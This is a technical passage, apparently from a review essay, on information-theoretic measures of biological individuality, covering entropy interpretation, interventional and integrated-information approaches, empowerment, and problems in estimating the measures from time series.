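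Goldstein and colleagues reply with the example of an isolated room containing a battery-powered heater, where you don't know whether the heater is on. After ten minutes the room's entropy is high if the heater was on and low if it was off. Your distribution gives both cases equal weight, so its Gibbs entropy is the average of the two values plus $k\log 2$, which is not the room's entropy in either case. Goldstein and colleagues also argue that heat flowed from hot to cold before there were observers, so observers have no role in the explanation. If the defender says that only rational beliefs count, then there is a correct $\rho$, and it no longer matters whether anybody believes it.

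The heater argument is a good one, but it applies to objective probabilities as well as to beliefs. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the result is the same if a coin toss inside the room decides whether the heater comes on. The probabilities are then objective facts about how someone prepared the room, and the Gibbs entropy is still wrong. The error comes from averaging over cases that differ on a large scale, and pooling the on and off bacteria in a flask averages over such cases too.

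The heater case is decisive in physics because chemists can measure the entropy of a room from temperatures and heat flows, so a wrong distribution produces a value that doesn't match the measurement. No instrument measures the $A^*$ of one bacterium, so the flask's 0.45 can't be tested this way.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Jaynes also accepts $S=k\log W$, where $W$ is the volume of a set of microstates, and Goldstein and colleagues also accept that what "looks the same" depends partly on human nature. They disagree about how much this matters. Goldstein and colleagues argue that the arbitrariness shrinks as the number of particles grows, while Jaynes argues that each choice of variables is legitimate for the experiments it covers. Jaynes also interprets $W$ without reference to beliefs, as a measure of how much control an experimenter has over the microstate when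 adjusting only the usual large-scale variables. Grad (1961) had already blamed much of the confusion on the belief that there is only one entropy, which he suspected had a theological origin.

The objectivist side of this debate offers little help with measures of individuality. The choice of probabilities is less arbitrary for $10^{23}$ particles, but a colony has only thousands of ants and the switch has only two positions. Boltzmann's entropy avoids the need for an ensemble by weighting states by their volume in phase space, but this weighting would be useless for living things. Goldstein and colleagues note that equilibrium typically takes up more than 99.99 percent of the available volume, and a bacterium in equilibrium is dead, so living states would have almost no weight.

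### An observer who knows everything

If the laws of nature are deterministic, and an observer knows them and the exact state of the bacterium and its surroundings, then every future state has probability 0 or 1 for that observer. All the entropies are zero, and so are all four measures, which therefore can't distinguish the bacterium from a puff of smoke or identify anything as an individual.

Reading the probabilities as physical chances has the same problem as the epistemic reading, because in a deterministic world the chance of each future state, given the exact present one, is also 0 or 1. Only the frequency reading avoids this problem, since an all-knowing observer can still count the cells in the flask, find that 10 percent are on, and calculate 0.45 bits.

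The formulas measure reductions in uncertainty, and this observer has no uncertainty to reduce. The zero therefore doesn't show that the formulas are faulty. In quantum physics, Goldstein and colleagues describe closed systems in a pure state, whose von Neumann entropy (the quantum counterpart of Gibbs's) is always zero. These systems still come to behave as if they were in thermal equilibrium. The bacterium likewise continues to repair its membrane and keep its switch on while its score is zero.

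The case therefore shows that if the probabilities are read epistemically, the score these measures give can't be a fact about the bacterium alone. It doesn't refute the measures or the epistemic reading taken separately. Someone who keeps the epistemic reading has to say whose information the score is relative to, though this doesn't by itself make individuality a matter of opinion. A fact about the bacterium alone would have to come from something other than an observer's uncertainty.

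The score can rise or fall as an observer learns more, although a defender might reply that real observers are never all-knowing and that the score simply falls with knowledge. For the XOR unit in an environment that flips it at random half the time, $A^*$ is 0 if the observer knows only these statistics. If the observer learns the environment's whole sequence in advance, but not the unit's state, $A^*$ rises to 1 bit, because the unit's present state now determines its next one. If the observer then learns the unit's state, $A^*$ drops back to 0, so two well-informed observers can disagree completely about this unit.

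### The system's own point of view

The last possibility is to use the information that the system itself has. The best argument for it is that whether a bacterium is an individual shouldn't depend on what a microbiologist knows. Fiorillo thinks scientists often get this wrong without noticing. Rieke and colleagues, for instance, set out to calculate the information a neuron's spikes carry about a stimulus from the neuron's point of view, but they used the stimulus frequencies that the experimenters had chosen as the starting probabilities. In Fiorillo's view, the uncertainty in such models belongs to the scientists, not the neuron.

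The same thing can happen with $A^*$. The 0.45 bits come from a count of the flask, which the cell has no access to. The cell's present and next states share 0.45 bits across the flask, but it is wrong to say that the cell *has* 0.45 bits of information about its future. Krakauer and colleagues come close to this error when they describe part of $A^*$ as private information that organisms contain and need in order to function. Fiorillo concedes that frequencies and an informed outsider's probabilities are usually about the same. The difference appears when the probabilities are based on the information inside the system instead.

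*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) works out mathematically how much an agent's view of the world can differ from an outside observer's. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. The paper describes an agent that senses the world, updates its internal state and acts. The agent cannot tell two states of the world apart if they lead to the same probabilities of sensor readings for every sequence of actions it could take. An outside observer who also knows the world's mechanism can draw finer distinctions.

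One of their examples has five world states and an agent that only watches, through a sensor that reads 0 or 1. In state 1 the reading is a fair coin toss, and the world then moves to state 2 or 3 with equal probability. State 2 always reads 0 and state 3 always reads 1. Both lead to state 4, where the world stays and every reading is again a fair coin toss. If the world starts in state 1, an observer who sees it enter state 2 knows that the next reading will be 0, which is a full bit of information about the sensor. The agent can never have that bit, because it sees only fair coin tosses, just as it would if the world had started in state 4.

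Ay and Löhr also prove, under some technical conditions, that there is an alternative mechanism for the world that uses only the distinctions the agent can draw and predicts the same readings. "The system's own model" can therefore pass every test available to the agent and still be wrong about the world. Their construction also determines only which states the agent can tell apart, so calculating $A^*$ still requires the probabilities of those states.

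Fiorillo's proposal fills that gap by making the probabilities conditional only on the physical state of the system that has the information. For a bacterium, that is its present state, $S_n=s$. But then the present state is certain, so $A^*$ and $A$ are both zero for every system, just as they were for the all-knowing observer, who had far more information. This can be avoided if one part of the system holds an imperfect record of another, which is plausible for a brain and less so for a genetic switch.

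A system's state may leave its environment uncertain, so $nC$ doesn't have to be zero. For the XOR unit, $nC = h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a flip. The unit has only two states and cannot store a value of $p$. Jaynes's rule assigns $p=1/2$ when the unit has no information about its environment, which makes $nC$ 1 bit even if the real environment never flips the unit.

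## Using interventions instead of observed frequencies

You can also learn a unit's mechanism $\varphi$ by setting its state yourself, many times to 0 and many times to 1, and watching what follows. This works for both states, however rarely the unit reaches one of them on its own. Several researchers have built information measures on such interventions. But mutual information is an average, so they still have to decide how much weight to give each setting.

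Interventions are attractive because they can remove individuality scores that come only from the environment. In an environment with memory, the unit that only copies its environment had an organismal individuality, $A^*$, of 0.705 bits, only because the environment changed slowly and so the unit's successive states resembled each other. Setting the unit's present state by a coin toss removes this resemblance, and $A^*$ drops to zero.

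### Ay and Polani's information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the method to putting dye in a river and looking for it downstream. A hat over a variable means that someone has set it, so $P(s'\mid\hat s)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ after someone puts the system in $s$. In the model of Krakauer and colleagues, setting the system's present state leaves the environment's present state as it was. Therefore

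$$P(s'\mid\hat s)=\sum_e P(e)\,\varphi(e,s;s')$$

The averaged mechanism $\bar\varphi$ inside $A^*$ has $P(e\mid s)$ where this formula has $P(e)$. The information flow from the present state to the next is otherwise the same as $A^*$:

$$I(S_n\to S_{n+1})=\sum_{s,s'}P(s)\,P(s'\mid\hat s)\,\log_2\frac{P(s'\mid\hat s)}{\sum_r P(r)\,P(s'\mid\hat r)}$$

The correlation between the present states of system and environment drops out, while the separate frequencies $P(s)$ and $P(e)$ remain. Ay and Polani keep the observed frequencies on purpose because they want to measure the flow in the undisturbed system. Information doesn't simply add up, so the information that injected noise carries through a system is not the flow that was there before.

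The method therefore changes nothing for the frozen unit. Its flow equals its $A^*$, which is $h(q)$, and a concrete unit in a known state still scores zero. Ay and Polani show that flow and mutual information are equal for any process whose next state depends only on its own present state. The XOR unit's state is independent of the environment's, so its flow also equals its $A^*$, which is $1-h(p)$.

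You can also hold the environment fixed in each of its states, measure the flow, and average the results over $P(e)$. The XOR unit then gets 1 bit for every $p$, because its present state determines its next state in either environment.

Information flow can distinguish mechanisms that produce identical records. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two units start in opposite states, with each equally likely to be the one at 0, and swap states at every step. This happens whether each unit copies the other or inverts its own state. If one unit is the system and the other is the environment, both mechanisms give $A^*=1$, $A=0$ and $nC=0$. But the one-step flow from environment to system, with the system's present state set by intervention, is 1 bit if the units copy each other and 0 if they invert themselves.

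No record of the two units could have shown this difference, because it depends on combinations of states that never occur, such as both units being 0. Even with observed weights, the flow depends on how the mechanism would behave in those combinations. Calculating the flow therefore requires an experiment or a model that you trust outside the data.

*Quantifying causal influences* argues that information flow, as a measure of causal strength, violates the paper's postulates on networks of three variables or fewer. It instead proposes a measure that compares the original distribution with the one that results from corrupting a causal link.

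### Bourrat's causal version of individuality

Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, applies this line of thought to Krakauer and colleagues' idea that an individual propagates information through time. Bourrat takes "propagates" causally, so earlier states must help to bring about later ones, and a thing that its surroundings rebuild at every step is not an individual. On this reading $nC$ is the wrong kind of quantity, because it relates the environment to the system. $A^*$ fails because the environment can be a common cause of both states, as it is for the copying unit. The proposed replacement is

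$$\hat A=I(S_{n+1};\hat S_n)$$

This gives zero for the copying unit, as it should. Bourrat also argues against having several kinds of individuality if they are all supposed to express one idea, and is surprised that Krakauer and colleagues didn't use the causal measures that some of them had helped develop years earlier.

Bourrat then claims that in the 2020 model $\hat A$ equals colonial individuality, $A$, and so $A$ was the best of the original measures. Bourrat argues that the environment's present state is the only confounder, so conditioning on it removes the confounding. The XOR unit is a counterexample. Its $A$ is 1 bit for every $p$, but its $\hat A$ is $1-h(p)$, which is zero when the environment flips it half the time. The difference is reversed for the welded switches with signs showing their positions, which have $A=0$ and $\hat A=1$.

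The mistake is in the order of averaging. $\hat A$ first averages the probabilities over the environment, as in the formula for $P(s'\mid\hat s)$ above, which is the standard correction for a confounder, and then measures the information. $A$ measures the information separately in each state of the environment and then averages it. Both are zero when the system's present state makes no difference to its next one, the case Bourrat had in mind. In general, $\hat A$ is a new measure that misses causes that work only in combination with the environment.

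An interventional measure also needs a probability distribution for the settings. Bourrat says in a footnote that this could be uniform, match the population under study, or cover a "normal" range of values, depending on what the measure is meant to explain. For the frozen unit known to be on, the result is 0 bits if the population is that unit alone, and 1 bit if the distribution is uniform over on and off.

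The paper uses $\hat A$ to study evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to many-celled organisms. A collective is a candidate individual if its $\hat A$, divided by the entropy of the settings, is at least as high as the score its members had before the transition. The division keeps a collective from scoring higher just because it has more possible states, but it also lets things with very few states score well, so the observer has to add a minimum. The collective must also keep its score when someone changes its environment, which would show that it no longer depends on outside conditions to hold it together. The XOR unit passes this test because its score is 1 bit in either environment, even though one of the two flips it at every step. Bourrat also concedes that $\hat A$ doesn't distinguish an organism from one of its tissues or from half of it.

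### Giving every state the same probability

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, also includes a rule for drawing boundaries. Under this rule, a patch of matter is a substrate of consciousness only if its integrated information exceeds that of every patch overlapping it (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated information theory*).

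IIT discards the observed frequencies altogether. It takes the rules by which the units update and the system's current state, and assumes that all states were equally likely beforehand. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic ϕ-like Measure*, gives the formula from an earlier version of the theory. If $X$ is the past state of the whole system and $y$ its current state, the effective information is

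$$\mathrm{ei}(X\to y)=H(X)-H(X\mid y),\qquad H(X)=\log_2(\text{number of states})$$

For the frozen unit, $H(X)$ is 1 bit and the current state determines the past state, so the effective information is 1 bit. This is true even for a single unit whose state is known, for which every measure based on observed frequencies was zero.

The next step is to ask how much of this information belongs to the whole and not to its parts. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) writes the averaged form as

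$$I(X;Y)-\sum_i I(X_i;Y_i)$$

where $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the past and present states of part $i$, and all past states are again equally likely. Apply this to the two units that swap states. If each copies the other, the whole carries 2 bits and the parts carry none, so the pair scores 2. If each inverts itself, the whole carries 2 bits and each part carries 1, so the pair scores 0. On this measure the copying units form one thing and the inverting units are two things, although their records are identical.

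The theory's advocates say that such information is intrinsic. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) requires that a conscious system's power to cause and undergo effects be "for itself". Barrett and colleagues interpret this to mean that it doesn't depend on any outside observer's point of view. Using equal probabilities seems to serve that aim, since the result depends only on the update rules and the current state, not on how long anyone watched or which other systems they pooled with this one.

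*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes the equal probabilities as IIT's model of an absence of information, against which IIT compares what the current state predicts. Jaynes's rule gives the same probabilities to an observer who knows only the list of possible states. IIT interprets them as a set of perturbations, while Jaynes interprets them as a state of knowledge.

### Which states, at what grain, against what background

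Making a unit's states equally likely still leaves open how to treat its environment. If the XOR unit's two states have equal probability, the information from its present state to its next is 1 bit if you hold the environment in its current state, $1-h(p)$ if you let the environment vary as it normally does, and 0 if you make the environment's states equally likely too. Yang and colleagues make the third choice, which removes $p$ but gives the same result for a calm environment as for a random one.

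Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, ran into this problem when they used a simplified version of IIT to separate an agent from its environment. Their model has two very large groups of on/off units. Units in the agent group influence each other and the environment, while units in the environment group respond only to the agent. According to Aguilera and Di Paolo, IIT treats the units outside the part under study as random noise. In large systems, this artificially shifts the critical point, the coupling strength at which the system's collective behaviour changes. They therefore let the outside units run normally.

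Near the critical point, the agent alone has more integrated information than the agent and environment together when the coupling between the groups is 0.8, and less when it is 1.2. The formulas put the changeover at exactly 1. The coupling is part of the mechanism, so a defender of interventions can welcome this dependence. However, how to treat the outside units is a choice of probabilities.

The result also depends on the grain, or level of detail, at which you describe a system. Suppose a switch never changes position and is either off or on, where "on" covers two finer positions, dim and bright. If off and on are equally likely, the switch's position carries 1 bit from one step to the next. If off, dim and bright are equally likely, "on" has probability two thirds, and the information about off versus on is only 0.92 bits. IIT uses the grain that maximizes integrated information. Barrett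 and colleagues object that nobody has investigated how to search all possible grains, and that at some grains the probabilities of the next state depend on earlier states as well as the current one. Giving every possible past equal probability doesn't always solve this, because for a random walk the result never converges as you include more of the past.

For continuous quantities, such as a neuron's voltage, a uniform distribution may not exist. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) notes that one does exist on any bounded interval, and that other ways of averaging over states can replace it elsewhere, as the maximally mixed state does in quantum theory. But even on a bounded interval the choice isn't unique, because it depends on which variable describes the state. If a spherical cell's diameter lies between 1 and 2 micrometres, the chance that it is below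 1.5 is one half if all diameters are equally likely, but about 34 percent if all volumes are.

### States the system never visits

The most serious objection is that uniform probabilities count states that never occur. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) explains that uniform probabilities measure what could have caused the current state, which is a property of the mechanism. Observed probabilities measure which states typically precede it, which is a property of the system's actual behaviour.

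Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, cite an estimate that the atoms of the bacterium *E. coli* can be arranged in about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ times as many ways as would make a living cell. Assigning every arrangement equal probability would therefore put almost all the weight on nonliving arrangements, as Boltzmann's weighting by volume does.

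IIT's defenders argue that this consequence is correct. Their theory equates existing physically with having causal power, and according to *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, a unit needs alternative states to make or register a difference. A unit that is off therefore contributes to the whole, because it could have been on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested this idea with a grid of logic gates that are all inactive. The grid's integrated information grows without limit as gates are added, although nothing in it ever happens. Barrett and colleagues answer that a high value doesn't mean a rich consciousness, and that the theory attributes to such a grid at most a single, unchanging experience of empty space.

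The appeal to alternatives is a good reason to count states that a system isn't in, but not to count them equally. Griffith adopts the uniform distribution mainly to allow comparison with earlier work, and notes that several other choices are plausible. In a theory of what holds an organism together, it is hard to see why an arrangement of atoms that the organism couldn't survive should have as much weight as one it passes through every day.

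### Empowerment

Instead of fixing the input distribution, you can search for the one that gives the highest score. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, do this for agents that act and sense. If $U$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $Z$ is what the agent's sensor reads afterwards, its empowerment is

$$\mathcal E=\max_{P(u)} I(U;Z)$$

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its sensor. It measures how many different outcomes the agent could reliably bring about and notice, regardless of which actions it actually takes.

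In one experiment the agent moves on an infinite grid and senses its own position. With five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues then add a box that the agent can push. If the sensor also registers where the box is, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can produce more outcomes that its sensor distinguishes. If the sensor doesn't register the box, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the world and the actions are the same.

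Empowerment is maximized over action distributions, so the modeler doesn't have to assume one, but still has to choose the sensors and actuators, the number of steps, and the state of the rest of the world. The actions must also be independent of that state. Because empowerment measures control, a thing that persists without acting has zero empowerment. To apply the same maximization to the frozen and XOR units, you have to treat setting the unit's present state as the action and its next state as the sensor reading.

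The table shows how much information, in bits, the present state carries about the next state. The third column uses the observed frequencies of both unit and environment, and the fourth makes all their states equally likely. The last column uses the frequencies of the unit's states that maximize the information, while the environment keeps its observed frequencies.

| Unit | Observed $A^*$ | Set, observed frequencies | Set, all states equal | Set, maximum |
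|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, known to be on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen, 10% of units on | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, never flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, flipped 11% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR, flipped half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying, environment with memory | 0.705 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three kinds of intervention correct the copying unit's score, but their results otherwise mostly differ. The XOR unit whose environment never flips it behaves exactly like a frozen unit. But when all states are made equally likely, the XOR unit scores 0 and the frozen unit scores 1, because the uniform distribution includes an environmental state that never occurs for the XOR unit.

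### Scrambling what a system knows about its surroundings

Kolchinsky and Wolpert intervene on the link between system and environment. They want to know which of the information a system has about its surroundings helps it to go on existing. They start from the joint distribution $P(s_0,e_0)$ and replace it with $P(s_0)P(e_0)$, which keeps the same systems and the same environments but pairs them at random. Then they let both versions run for a time $\tau$ and compare how well the system has lasted. As a measure of lasting they use low entropy, so the value of the information is

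$$\Delta V=H(S_\tau)_{\text{scrambled}}-H(S_\tau)_{\text{actual}}$$

Birds that store food remember where they put it. If you move each bird to a random part of the forest, more of them die within a year, so this information has a high value. Swapping rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble in a year. Swapping hurricanes between patches of warm ocean makes little difference over an hour.

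Scrambling only part of the information shows how much of it matters. In a simulation, an agent stands in the middle of five places and knows which one holds food, which gives it $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits of information. The agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them, and only 1.37 bits help to keep it alive. Scrambling all the information raises entropy by 22.1 bits after five steps.

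For the frozen unit, as for the rock, $\Delta V$ is zero because the environment has no effect on it. $\Delta V$ is also zero for the XOR unit if its initial state is independent of the environment's, because there is no correlation to scramble. Now suppose the XOR unit starts in 0 or 1 with equal probability and the environment always starts in the same state as the unit. The unit then always ends the first step in state 0, but after scrambling it ends in either state with equal probability, so $\Delta V$ is 1 bit. Its $A^*$ and $A$ for that step are both zero because its next state is certain, although that certainty gives the best possible score on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of how well a system lasts.

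Low entropy is also an imperfect sign of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. They say that the scientist chooses this standard of survival, and they call the choices of system, timescale and starting distribution "subjective" too. They suggest that these choices could be made more objectively by maximization. The best starting distribution would then be the one under which the system gains most from the information it has about its environment. For a bird, that distribution describes the circumstances it is best suited to, which may not be the ones it lives in.

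Without maximizing, the method assigns zero value to everything the bird remembers when there is only one bird and you know its state and its forest's. The starting distribution is then a single pair of states with probability 1, so pairing bird and forest states at random returns the same pair. Doubrovinski's proposal for single histories also uses interventions, but combines them with algorithmic information instead of Shannon's.

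## Estimating the measures from one time series

A researcher who has only one record of a system and its environment, with no population data, experiments or trusted model, usually estimates the measures by treating the moments of the record as if they were members of an ensemble. The researcher chooses the states, counts transitions, plugs the frequencies into the formulas, corrects for bias and tests the result against shuffled data. Each step relies on an assumption that the researcher can't fully check from the record.

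### Choosing the states

The researcher has to decide which measurements belong to the system and which to the environment, how finely to divide them, and how long a time step lasts. In the 2014 version of their theory, Krakauer and colleagues concede that researchers can know few of these things in advance, and that the regularities they look for probably won't show up over very short or very long times. They expect the search for individuals to settle the choices. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n-2$ ways of splitting $n$ variables into a system and an environment, so a search over 20 variables has to compare more than a million splits. If the scores are noisy, the highest of them is probably an overestimate.

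The states must also include everything in the past that helps predict the future. *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* (Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a pendulum at its lowest point, which may be swinging left, swinging right or hanging still. You need its last two positions to tell which.

Leaving past values out of the system's state can reverse the conclusion drawn from the measures. For example, a unit repeats the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, and a lamp next to it shows its previous digit. If the system's state is only the current digit, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so organismal individuality, $A^*$, is 0. The lamp's digit and the current digit together determine the next one, so environmental determination, $nC$, is 1 bit, although the lamp has no effect on the unit. If the state is the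 last two digits, $A^*$ is 2 bits and $nC$ is 0.

The assumption at this step is that earlier states add nothing once you know the present ones:

$$I(S_{n+1};\,S_{n-1},E_{n-1}\mid S_n,E_n)=0$$

Some processes never satisfy this, however many past steps their states include. *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains* (2026) defines information transfer for processes of unbounded memory, first for blocks of $k$ steps and then as the limit when $k$ grows. The limit exists because knowing more of the past can't increase uncertainty. A finite record limits how large $k$ can be, because two series with two states each have $4^k$ possible pasts of length $k$, which is more than a million at $k=10$.

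### From counts to scores

Next, the researcher counts how often each combination of present system state, present environment state and next system state occurs, and divides by the number of transitions $N$:

$$\hat P(s,e,s')=\frac{c(s,e,s')}{N}$$

Pooling the transitions in one time series assumes stationarity, meaning that every transition is drawn from the same distribution. The fraction of visits to $(s,e)$ that lead to $s'$ estimates the mechanism $\varphi$. This estimate remains good if the input distribution drifts, provided the mechanism stays fixed and the series contains enough visits to $(s,e)$. The same drift can make the weights $\hat P(s,e)$ poor estimates.

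The frequencies then take the place of probabilities. This turns the earlier formula for organismal individuality into an estimate, $\hat A^*$, and the other two scores become

$$\hat A=\sum \hat P(s,e,s')\log_2\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,e)}{\hat P(s'\mid e)},\qquad \widehat{nC}=\sum \hat P(s,e,s')\log_2\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,e)}{\hat P(s'\mid s)}$$

The second of these is a one-step transfer entropy, a measure that neuroscientists and others use to detect information passing from one series to another. Much of the work on estimation is therefore about transfer entropy, and it applies directly to $nC$.

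These plug-in estimates tend to be positive even when the true value is zero. In a finite record, unrelated series match a little by chance, and since the estimate can't go below zero, no negative errors offset the positive ones. *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025) reports that the standard estimate is rarely zero even for completely uncorrelated series, and is far too high when counts are sparse.

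When each combination occurs many times, a standard approximation gives the size of the bias. If the system has $K_S$ states, the environment has $K_E$, and no real dependence exists, then

$$\text{bias of }\hat A^*\approx\frac{(K_S-1)^2}{2N\ln 2},\qquad \text{bias of }\widehat{nC}\approx\frac{K_S(K_S-1)(K_E-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

With ten states each and 5,000 transitions, $\hat A^*$ is too high by about 0.012 bits and $\widehat{nC}$ by about 0.12. This tenfold difference matters for individuality because estimates from a short record overstate the environment's part. The researcher can subtract the bias if the transitions behave like independent draws and the counts aren't sparse. *Transfer entropy for finite data* instead changes the measure to include the information needed to specify the joint frequencies. The new measure agrees with the old one for long records and allows a significance test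 without simulation.

Most researchers still test significance by simulation. For $A^*$, they can shuffle the system's states, which keeps the frequency of each state but breaks the dependence between successive states. For $nC$, they shuffle only the environment's series. They compute the score for many shuffled copies, and the p-value is the share of copies that score at least as high as the original data.

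The scrambling should destroy only the link under test. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) looks for resources whose use predicts power shortages elsewhere on a grid, and it builds artificial source series that keep important statistical properties of the real one. This matters when the chosen states miss some of the system's memory. Two unrelated slow series will then often drift together in a short record, while randomly reordered ones rarely do, so comparing the two makes the drift look like a link. Passing the test shows only that a score is probably above zero, not that it is high enough to make the thing an individual.

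### What the ergodic theorems allow

Two theorems justify letting one record stand in for an ensemble. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem concerns averages over time. If a process is stationary, the average of almost any quantity along almost every record settles down to a limit. If the process is also ergodic, the limit is the ensemble average:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(S_n,E_n,S_{n+1})=\mathbb E\,[f(S_1,E_1,S_2)]$$

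Let $f$ be 1 when a particular combination of states occurs and 0 otherwise. The left side is then the frequency of that combination in the record, and the right side is its probability. With finitely many states, $\hat A^*$, $\hat A$ and $\widehat{nC}$ therefore converge to their true values. Without ergodicity, the limit can differ from one record to another, as with the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins.

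The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem is about the probability of the record as a whole. Take minus the logarithm of that probability, which measures how surprising the record is, and divide by its length. For a stationary ergodic process this surprise per step approaches a constant $R$, the entropy rate, along almost every record:

$$-\frac1N\log_2 P(s_1,\dots,s_N)\;\longrightarrow\;R$$

Nearly all long records have a probability of roughly $2^{-NR}$, so the one the researcher has should be typical. When the system's next state depends only on its present state, $R=H(S_{n+1}\mid S_n)$ and $A^*=H(S_n)-R$. But the $P$ in the formula is the true probability model, which the researcher doesn't know.

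Both theorems describe what happens as $N$ goes to infinity. They don't give the record length needed for a good estimate, because that depends on how quickly the effect of the process's starting state fades.

### A unit that flips once in a thousand steps

Suppose a unit has two states and flips between them with probability 0.001 at each step. The process is ergodic with a uniform stationary distribution, so the theorems apply. Its true score is $A^*=1-h(0.001)=0.989$ bits.

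In a 100-step recording, the chance of seeing no flip is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 percent. A record with no flip contains only one state, so every estimated entropy is zero and $\hat A^*$ is 0. If the record contains one flip, the estimate depends on when the flip occurs. It is about 0.93 bits if the flip comes halfway through and 0.39 bits if it comes at the tenth step.

| Steps recorded | Chance of no flip | Average $\hat A^*$, in bits |
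|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.98 |

Nearly all the error is in the estimate of $H(S_n)$. The unit changes state so rarely that a record can contain no flips. Such a record gives an estimate of 0 for both the entropy rate and $H(S_n)$, whose true values are 0.011 and 1.

The last two steps of the procedure don't help. The bias correction is zero because only one state appears in the series. Shuffling a constant series returns the same series, so every shuffled copy gives the same value as the original, and the test gives no evidence of individuality in a unit that almost never changes.

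The record must be long compared with the slowest change in the system. Here the average wait between flips is 1,000 steps, and once the record is many times longer than that, the average shortfall is about 0.7 bits multiplied by the wait and divided by the record's length. This is about 0.07 bits for a record of 10,000 steps and 0.007 bits for one of 100,000. For estimating how often the unit is on, a record of 10,000 steps gives only about as much information as ten independent observations. Applying this rule requires outside knowledge of the slowest change, because a record without flips fits a unit that flips every 1,000 steps and a unit that never flips equally well.

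### Windows and repeated trials

Many real systems aren't stationary at any length of record. A common remedy is to cut the record into windows and treat the process as stationary within each. The windows must be much longer than the system's ordinary fluctuations and much shorter than the time over which its probabilities drift. If no length meets both conditions, the method fails. A researcher who slid a 100-step window along the record of the flipping unit would get zero most of the time and high scores around each flip. That could look like an individual appearing and disappearing, though the unit's rule never changes.

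Gómez-Herrero, Wu and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing coupling dynamics from an ensemble of time series*, call time windows impractical when interactions change quickly. For slow change, they mention the partial remedy of including more of the past in the state, so that the drifting parameter becomes an extra variable. This assumes that the parameter's present value can be inferred from recent history.

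Their own method uses repeated trials. If someone can run the same process many times, the researcher can pool what happened at step 40 of every run instead of pooling steps within a run. The probabilities may then differ from step to step as long as they are the same at a given step in every run:

$$P(S_{40}=s \text{ in run } 1)=P(S_{40}=s\text{ in run }2)=\cdots$$

Gómez-Herrero and colleagues simulated three noisy processes, each of which influenced the next with a strength that rose and fell over 1,500 steps, and repeated the run 50 times. By pooling the runs, they recovered when each influence began and ended and how it varied in between. When they estimated the transfer separately in each run and averaged the results, they found nothing significant. They also tested two electronic circuits, with a computer varying the coupling between them. From 180 runs, they recovered the coupling's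 100-sample cycle and its 20-sample delay.

Wollstadt and colleagues argue that transfer entropy by definition requires many realizations, so researchers should assume stationarity only when they cannot get copies or repetitions. When there are too few repetitions, they pool data across both runs and short time windows. For the significance test, they shuffle whole runs, pairing the source series from one run with the target series from another. This preserves the dynamics of each series and removes only the link between them. They must estimate transfer entropy again for every shuffled set. In their analysis of brain recordings from 15 people, one experimental condition would have taken 8,200 hours without graphics processors, which cut the time by a factor of about 50.

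The method assumes that the process is "locked" to the start of the trial, as Gómez-Herrero and colleagues put it. If a response comes at step 40 in one run and step 60 in the next, combining the runs blurs it. The method also assumes that the runs are interchangeable, which is doubtful for anything that learns from one run to the next.

Pooling runs would give a good estimate for the flipping unit if about half the copies start on, because a thousand copies watched for 100 steps would flip about 100 times in total. But experimenters like to keep conditions constant. If they switch every copy on before each run, $A^*$ starts at 0, as it did for the bacterium's switch, and reaches only 0.43 by the hundredth step.

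*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) applies the ensemble method to the individuality measures themselves. It simulates an ecosystem of species that reproduce, mutate and help or harm one another. The populations settle for a while, collapse and settle again with different species, so the process isn't stationary. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate and used all the runs to estimate the mutual information at each generation. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had a higher $A^*$ per species than single species did. At mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, just below the level at which no stable population survives, single species had the highest $A^*$ per species.

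Rajpal and colleagues divide each group's score by the number of species to allow for bias that grows with the number of variables. Their estimator treats the populations as Gaussian, and if the data were Gaussian, the bias for six species and 10,000 runs would be only about 0.003 bits. The division therefore mainly gives an average per species, and the comparison between group sizes depends on accepting that average. The score also describes 10,000 ecosystems with different starting conditions, so it partly measures how much those ecosystems differ, as the score for a flask of bacteria does. A field ecologist has only one ecosystem, and Rajpal and colleagues say that applying their methods to real data needs more work.

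### Assuming a model

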